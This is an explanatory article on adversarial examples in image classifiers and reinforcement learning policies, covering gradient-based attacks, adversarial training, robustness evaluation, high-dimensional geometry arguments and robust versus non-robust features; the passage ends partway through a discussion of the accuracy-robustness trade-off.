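# Adversarial examples: how bias and poor generalisation make learned models vulnerable, and what this means for trusting reinforcement learning policies

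## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the colour values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly then names some other object, often with high confidence. The same method works on programs that learn to act, such as game players and robot controllers, and makes them choose the wrong action. Researchers have known of the problem for more than a decade and still disagree about its cause. Some blame bias, meaning that the data or the training steers models towards fragile patterns. Others blame poor generalisation, where the model learns something that holds on its training examples but fails on inputs very close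 to them. A third group attributes the problem to the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

By 2004, before anyone had fooled modern neural networks, spammers could get past some simpler learned filters by padding their messages with harmless words. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make AlexNet, then a leading object-recognition network, output a label they had chosen. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

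Whether a change to an image fools a network depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 that reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times stronger, made the digits hardly readable for people, yet the network still labelled half of them correctly.

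The result was puzzling because one of these networks got every training digit right and only 1.54% of new digits wrong, yet it failed on pictures that look the same as the ones it handles well. Szegedy and colleagues suggested as a possible explanation that the bad inputs are extremely rare but lie near virtually every picture, much as the rational numbers are spread among the reals. Ordinary testing would then almost never find one. They said that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs appear.

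### Measuring a small change

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. When the input is an image, x is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the field's standard benchmark, contains small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label, turns the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable label.

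Training adjusts the network's parameters θ, its internal numbers, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on input x with correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. It is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is 1%. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gives a slope for each pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.

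Researchers usually measure the size of a change δ with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm that the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, so the attacker may move every colour value by up to eight of its 255 steps. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, draws on 98 published models with results at that budget and only 20 with results at the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

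The two budgets permit different changes. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, which the L-infinity budget allows, produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing only one value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L-infinity budget. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a norm and an ε.

The budget is a crude proxy for the requirement that the right answer stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Earlier researchers had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which suggests that their attack was weak. Even within smaller budgets, a change optimised against many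 models at once sometimes starts to look meaningful to people too, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) illustrated with a series of altered images. If people would give the altered image a different label, it is no longer an adversarial example in the sense used here.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Robust accuracy can be zero even when clean accuracy is high. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy for a budget of 8/255.

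### How an attacker finds the change

An attack is a search. Given a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y, the attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

That is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, which is harder to get. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, preferred targeted attacks on large photograph collections because an untargeted error, such as calling a German shepherd a Doberman, may not mean much. Most attacks below are white-box, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters and has to work from the network's outputs or from a substitute model.

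Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and minimised the size of the change, which took a slow optimisation for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the field's best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues added such a change, with ε = 0.007, to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprint in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*. No value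 changed by more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, but thousands changed at once, each in the direction that raised the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these small effects add up because the networks are nearly linear.

A single step is quick but assumes that the slopes at the starting picture hold all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

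xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region if a step takes it outside. With an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. If ε is 8 and α is 2, a pixel value that moves in the same direction four times reaches its limit, and the projection stops it from moving further while other pixels continue to change. Attackers usually run the attack from several random starting points within the budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a typical setup of twenty steps, each a quarter of the budget, with three random starts, and kept the worst outcome for each image.

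A network's measured accuracy under attack depends on which attack is used. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks and tested it against changes of at most 8 out of 255 to each pixel value. It labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. The result is decent evidence that PGD is a strong attack, though they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

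### Training against attacks

If an attacker needs little computation to find inputs that a network misclassifies, the obvious remedy is to train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean digits and digits altered by the one-step attack equally in the training loss, regenerating the altered digits against the current network as it trained. The error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Random noise has no preferred direction, so on average it cancels out along the few directions that increase the error.

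Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses, a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each training example that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation trains the network to lower the average of those worst-case losses (E stands for the average over the data). In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on every batch of images, updates the parameters on the altered images and repeats. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a small loss on the altered images does not guarantee a small loss under every permitted change.

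The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends a good deal on the strength of the attack used, and also on the network's size. When larger perturbations were allowed, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks resisted only those attacks and had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images. The larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training but 87.3% with adversarial training.

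Later methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust models, and Nicholas Carlini's web page *Initial Query* has an older copy of its CIFAR-10 table. The top entry in that copy, a 2023 model trained with 50 million synthetic images, had 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy. Such scores depend heavily on the perturbation budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a smaller type of network trained with PGD scored 46.95% at 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

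### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

Robust accuracy depends on every change within the budget, and nobody can try them all. An attack tries a few. If it succeeds, the network is vulnerable on that input, but if it fails, either no harmful change exists or the attack missed it. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, pointed out that a badly tuned attack makes this bound loose, so the model looks more robust than it is.

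This has misled researchers repeatedly. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built three attacks that succeeded every time on both defended and undefended networks. Two years later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven worked by disrupting the gradients that attackers follow, without removing the adversarial examples. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on disrupting gradients.

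A defence can block the attacker's gradient calculation by passing each image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. PGD then has no reliable direction to follow. Because the cleaned image closely resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the defence as usual in the forward direction but treated the cleaning step as if it did nothing when computing gradients. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack. Where a defence relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

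The effect can be unintentional. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but pushes the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no slope to follow, and the network looks robust. The paper introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved forms of PGD and one method that needs no gradients. When tested with AutoAttack, almost all of more than 50 published models were less robust than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

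AutoAttack is now the standard test, though Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum. Signs of spoiled gradients include a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or an attack with no budget limit that still fails. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defence can pass all the usual checks and still owe its score to spoiled gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a more demanding test, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and uses attacks designed specifically for it. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robustness, but in 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on data such as CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

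### Bias, generalisation and learned policies

"Bias" here means a systematic preference for some patterns or solutions over others. It can come from the data, which may contain patterns that predict the label but that a person would not use to identify the object. If most training photographs of boats show water, then water predicts "boat", and a classifier that relies on water has learned something true of its data. Bias can also come from the model's design. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, applies the same small filters at every position and so favours local patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues also stressed that designers choose near-linear components because they are easier to train.

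The training algorithm also adds an implicit bias. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example that requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit. Gradient descent, started from (0, 0) with small steps, ends at (1, 2), the pair with the smallest L2 norm, even though the training objective does not require a small norm. A similar bias may determine whether a large network ends up robust. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a large enough network can represent a function that resists attack, but that nothing in ordinary training favours such a function. Bias here does not mean social bias, such as unfair treatment of a group of people, or the bias in the bias–variance decomposition, which statisticians use to split a model's expected error into parts.

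Generalisation can mean three things. In the ordinary sense, a model generalises if it does well on unseen inputs of the same kind as its training inputs, which is what clean accuracy on a test set measures. A model generalises robustly if its resistance to small changes in its training inputs carries over to unseen ones. The networks of Szegedy and colleagues had no such resistance to carry over, because tiny changes brought their accuracy to zero even on the digits they had trained on. Finally, a model can generalise under distribution shift, where the inputs met in use differ from those in training because of, for example, another camera, fog or a new hospital. These differences may be large and obvious, and need not involve an attacker. A model can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, so saying that it "fails to generalise" explains little without specifying which inputs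 it fails on.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward instead of labelled examples. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as the positions and speeds of everything in a video game. The program receives an observation of that state, perhaps only the pixels on the screen, and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a numerical reward r. The policy π is the rule that maps observations to actions, and today it is usually a neural network. The goal of training is a policy with a high return, the total reward over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Some programs learn an estimate of Q and take the action with the highest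 value, much as a classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a small change to the observation can make them choose a worse action. The worse action lowers the return, and the loss can grow because the action also changes the states that follow.

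## Does high-dimensional input make vulnerability unavoidable?

High-dimensional input makes small attacks far more effective than random noise, but nobody has shown that it makes vulnerability unavoidable on photographs. The argument that dimension is to blame starts from the fact that many small changes to an input add up.

### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues based the argument on a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total is above or below zero. For weights w and input x, this total, or score, is w·x, and changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε moves the score furthest by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight, or the reverse.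 With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn. Since ε doesn't depend on n, the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If a linear model's weights are all either m or −m, and an attacker can change each input by up to 8/255, the worst-case change moves the score by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 8/255, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 1.7m. The attacker's change is about 55 times as effective as a random one of the same size, which would explain why networks that tolerate heavy random noise fail under a faint attack.

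For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging change possible within a given L-infinity budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99%. The success of this one-step attack on deep networks supports their view that such networks are nearly linear too. However, PGD, which takes several steps, does better, and Salvatore and colleagues take this as a sign that curvature also matters.

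### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument unconvincing because the score of the original picture also grows with the number of inputs. A change of 96m can reverse a small score but not a much larger one. Suppose all pixel values are around 0.5. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the products of weights and pixel values mostly cancel, the score is typically about 28m, and the attacker can easily reverse it. If the weights match a pattern that runs through the whole picture, the products reinforce one another and the score can reach many hundreds of m, which is too large for the attacker to reverse.

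To test the role of dimension, Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200, which has more than 50 times as many inputs. Both classifiers got 2.7% of digits wrong. To make them misclassify 99%, an attacker needed a change with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra inputs made the classifier hardly any more vulnerable.

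They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or white in the right. The classifier learned to ignore the noise. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and then a person couldn't say which class the image belongs to either.

Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of these images with pure noise, which a classifier can label correctly only by memorising it. When they trained with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, the noise hardly changed the classifier. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise. Barely visible changes to an image could then fool it, even though the images had as many pixels as before and the classifier was still linear.

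Tanay and Griffin attribute this vulnerability to the boundary between the classes tilting towards the data. Suppose two classes lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with almost no variation in the second coordinate. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. Using the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ instead labels both classes equally well but puts the boundary only about 0.01 away from them. An attacker can cross it by slightly changing the second coordinate, which hardly varies in real data. The tilt has little effect on ordinary accuracy. For normally distributed data whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another, they calculated that tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of points.

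On real digits, weaker regularisation tilted the boundary further, and the changes needed to fool the classifier became smaller and more noise-like. Because the changes that fool deep networks look similar, Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have a non-linear version of the same fault. They did not demonstrate this, and admitted that they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively. A follow-up, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

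### Limits that apply to every classifier

A more ambitious argument depends only on how a classifier divides up the space of inputs, not on how it works. It relies on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional shapes. Many places on a globe are far from the equator, but on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, almost the whole surface is close to it. If you take one half of that sphere and add everything within a distance of 0.1, you leave out less than one part in seven million of the surface, even though the far pole is 1.57 away. Any other region that covers at least half the surface expands at least as fast.

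Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere, and draw a random member of that class. With probability at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

either the classifier already gets that point wrong or a change of length at most ε moves it to another label. Here n is the number of dimensions and V is the peak density of the class compared with an even spread over the sphere. The proof is short. The other labels cover at least half the sphere, so nearly every point is within ε of them. None of this depends on neural networks, and the result would hold equally for a human who labelled every point.

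The bound weakens as V grows, and a class packed into a small region has a very high peak density. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, where the corresponding bound for L2 changes is 1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), and U is again the peak density of the class. If a class is spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and at the usual L2 budget of 0.5 the classifier gets at least 87% of its members wrong, either as they are or after a permitted change. If the class is instead spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides half as long, U is 2 to the power 3,072, or about 10⁹²⁵, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε passes about 18.

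Photographs may be even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels are so similar. If they occupy a lower-dimensional surface within the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues replied that adding a little noise to every pixel gives the class some volume, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images. This works in principle, but the density can still be enormous. A classifier could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "don't know" on most of the cube, although an attacker could then push images into that region. The bound is weaker for the L-infinity norm. At 8/255 it guarantees nothing even for evenly spread classes, and a tighter version helps only when the classifier assigns a small share of the cube to a class.

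Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether higher dimension alone makes classifiers more vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness per pixel stays the same. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool as the images grew. This effect disappeared after adversarial training, so the extra fragility at high resolution came from the training. In the adversarially trained networks, each doubling of the image's width doubled the L2 change needed to fool them, as the proof predicts.

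They then compared CIFAR-10, with its 3,072 inputs, to digits enlarged to 3,136. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training, although the two problems have nearly the same dimension and ten classes each. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more widely. They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength. (Related mathematics links a classifier's error rate in noise to its distance from the nearest error, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains.)

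### How far apart the classes are

If photographs of different classes lay very close together in pixel space, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of about 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, it was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. The smallest distances between test images and training images of other classes were at least as large.

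They proved that such a gap makes a robust classifier possible. If members of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can measure the distance from an input to each class and choose the nearest. An input changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the largest change usually allowed. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it guarantees nothing for classes as compact as these may be.

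The measurement is weaker evidence than the proof, however, because Yang and colleagues had a finite sample, while the theorem concerns every image that could belong to a class. Two unrelated images nearly always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 values. Even randomly labelled images of pure noise would pass the same test, although no classifier could learn to predict the labels of new ones. The gap between samples therefore rules out overlap among the images in the dataset as a reason for vulnerability, but it doesn't establish how far apart the classes are.

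Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They argued that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. They also built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. This shows that the networks can represent such a solution, but not that training can find one that works on new images.

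### Networks with random weights

The linearity argument does hold when the weights are unrelated to the image, as they are in untrained networks. Mathematicians had already proved that small changes can reverse the output of random networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Convolutional networks were harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights across the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extended the result to them, but the changes it allowed were larger than necessary, and the proof did not show how to find them.

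Daniely and Mehalel closed both gaps in February 2026 with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They considered a convolutional network that chooses between two labels, with weights drawn from the random distribution that engineers commonly use to start training. For any fixed input with values no larger than 1, one gradient step reverses the network's decision with probability at least 95%. The step's length is bounded by a constant that doesn't grow with the number of input values, d. If most input values are well away from zero, the length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the input. For an image with 3,072 values around 0.5, that is about 0.5 multiplied by an unspecified constant.

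The proof shows that the score of a random network is unlikely to be large, that its gradient is unlikely to be small, and that the gradient hardly changes within a short distance of the input. A short step against the gradient therefore moves the score past zero. A much smaller change would not work in general, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of this order of magnitude.

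The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a number of channels that shrinks by at least a certain factor from each layer to the next, a large enough image and a smooth activation function. The last condition excludes ReLU, which is very common but has a kink at zero, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for it. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers untrained networks, which nobody uses to label photographs. Their answers are arbitrary, so reversing one is not a meaningful error. The theorem shows that training starts from a function that is fragile nearly everywhere, but the proof does not cover what happens once training changes the weights.

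### The regions a trained network is confident about

Salvatore and colleagues studied trained networks and proposed in March 2026 that the relevant dimension is that of the network's "perceptual manifold" for each class, rather than that of the image. They define this manifold as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns the class with more than 90% probability. They argued that if the manifold extends in nearly every direction through the space of images, every photograph is close to some part of it, including photographs of other things.

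They sampled this set by gradient ascent. Each run starts from an image of random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The program repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen class, clips the values back to the permitted range and stops once the probability passes 90%. They then estimated the dimension of the resulting collection of images. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

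(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 3,072 if CIFAR-10-sized images vary equally in every direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the natural photographs in a class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figure was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and still about 20 for the photographs.

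A simplified model connects dimension to distance. Salvatore and colleagues replaced the confident set by an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the unit cube differ by 1/6 in squared distance, on average, along each direction. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the whole of that difference counts. In the remaining d directions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. In their simulation the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extended in all 3,072 directions. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, though, whereas a change within the 8/255 budget is at most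 1.74 long. The model explains why a high-dimensional region is relatively near, but it doesn't put the region within reach of an ordinary attack.

Next they compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies ranging from zero to more than 70%. More robust networks had confident sets that were lower in dimension and further from random noise. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. Samples from most networks looked like noise to people. A few samples turned into recognisable animals, but only in the most robust networks and only for the classes with the lowest dimension. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these were horses, dogs and deer, whose classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

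This correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training may both make a network robust and shrink its confident sets, without either effect causing the other. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension, so the comparison can't show whether a lower dimension itself makes a network more robust. A direct test would shrink the confident sets by some means other than training on attacks and then measure robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues recommend reducing the dimension as a goal for future training methods, but they didn't run this test.

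Another problem with the sampling method is that the samples keep much of the variety of their starting noise. For the least robust networks, the ascent barely has to move an image before the network becomes confident, so the samples are little more than the starting noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. With the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used, pure noise would produce a participation ratio of about 3,063. Their figure of 3,060 therefore shows a real defect, that the network gives confident labels right next to almost any noise image, but it doesn't measure the shape of the whole set. In their favour, when they started from photographs and aimed for the truck class, the distances closely tracked those from noise across networks and were slightly shorter.

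The comparison with natural photographs is also uneven. People would recognise a cat in a drawing or a badly corrupted photograph, so camera images cover only part of what they would call a cat. Robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to the photographs they label correctly, so the 90% threshold excludes many real photographs of the class from their confident sets.

For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the set contained every image whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. Photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple description. Small images optimised for "a photo of a cat" had a participation ratio of 2,650. At full size the ratio exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave an indistinguishable result. CLIP will evidently match noise-like images to almost anything. But because the meaningless caption gave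 the same dimension as the meaningful ones, the measure is of little use for understanding how CLIP represents any particular concept.

### What small changes do to people

Human vision is strong evidence that high-dimensional input does not make vulnerability unavoidable. A change of 8/255 that cuts a network's accuracy to zero usually goes unnoticed by people, who still see a dog as a dog. If the number of pixels alone made vulnerability unavoidable at that budget, people looking at the same images would be vulnerable too. However, human vision has faced only indirect attacks, because nobody can compute its gradient. An attacker has to design the change on a network and hope that it also fools people.

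Such attacks do have some effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that changes which fool many networks also influence people who see the image only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which was more cat-like, though neither looked like a cat. With budgets of 2 to 16 out of 255, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the copy that the networks favoured. The bias was between 3 and 7 percentage points across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, and it grew with the budget.

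In one of the experiments, the second copy carried the same change flipped left to right, so the change was the same size but no longer matched the photograph. The bias remained, so people were responding to more than the amount of distortion. Still, being slightly more likely to call one picture of a vase cat-like is very different from mistaking the vase for a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues stressed that the original object dominates when people just name what they see.

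Studies of more visibly altered or synthetic images disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can often anticipate the label a network will give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell to nearly chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and possible answers. Guessing the label a network will give is also a different task from being fooled by the image.

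Small image changes affect people most when they are computed on adversarially trained networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that such changes often altered which object people reported and could steer them towards a chosen category, while equally constrained changes computed on ordinary networks left their judgements stable. If people's judgements define the correct label, a network that changes its label along with them has made no mistake. But images that people place in different categories can evidently lie closer together than the photographs in a dataset do, so the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured probably overstate how much robustness any classifier could achieve.

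## Do models rely on patterns that predict well but break easily?

Image classifiers rely on patterns that predict well but break easily, and standard attacks that stay within the usual limit on image changes work mainly by manipulating these patterns. But a network also has weaknesses that match no pattern in the data, and an attacker who looks for them can fool it just as often.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, including fragile patterns too faint for people to notice, because training rewards it only for correct labels. If a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as ears do, training does not favour the ears. An attacker can then alter the texture so that it predicts a different label, and leave the ears alone. On this account, the classifier has learned something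 true about its data, and its error comes from using a texture that people expect it to ignore.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that over the data its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

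The feature then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful but non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but doesn't satisfy the second even for γ = 0. It predicts the label on real data, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong one.

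Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already built a toy problem that contains both kinds. Each input has one reliable number, x₁, which equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak number has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will do better with the average than with x₁.

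An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1, so the sign of x₁ stays the same. But shifting each weak number by 0.06 against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The attack lowers the usefulness of x₁ from 0.90 to 0.84, and that of the average, once scaled to a variance of 1, from 0.95 to −0.95.

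### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In this toy problem no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if p is the probability that x₁ is right and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% for both clean and robust accuracy.

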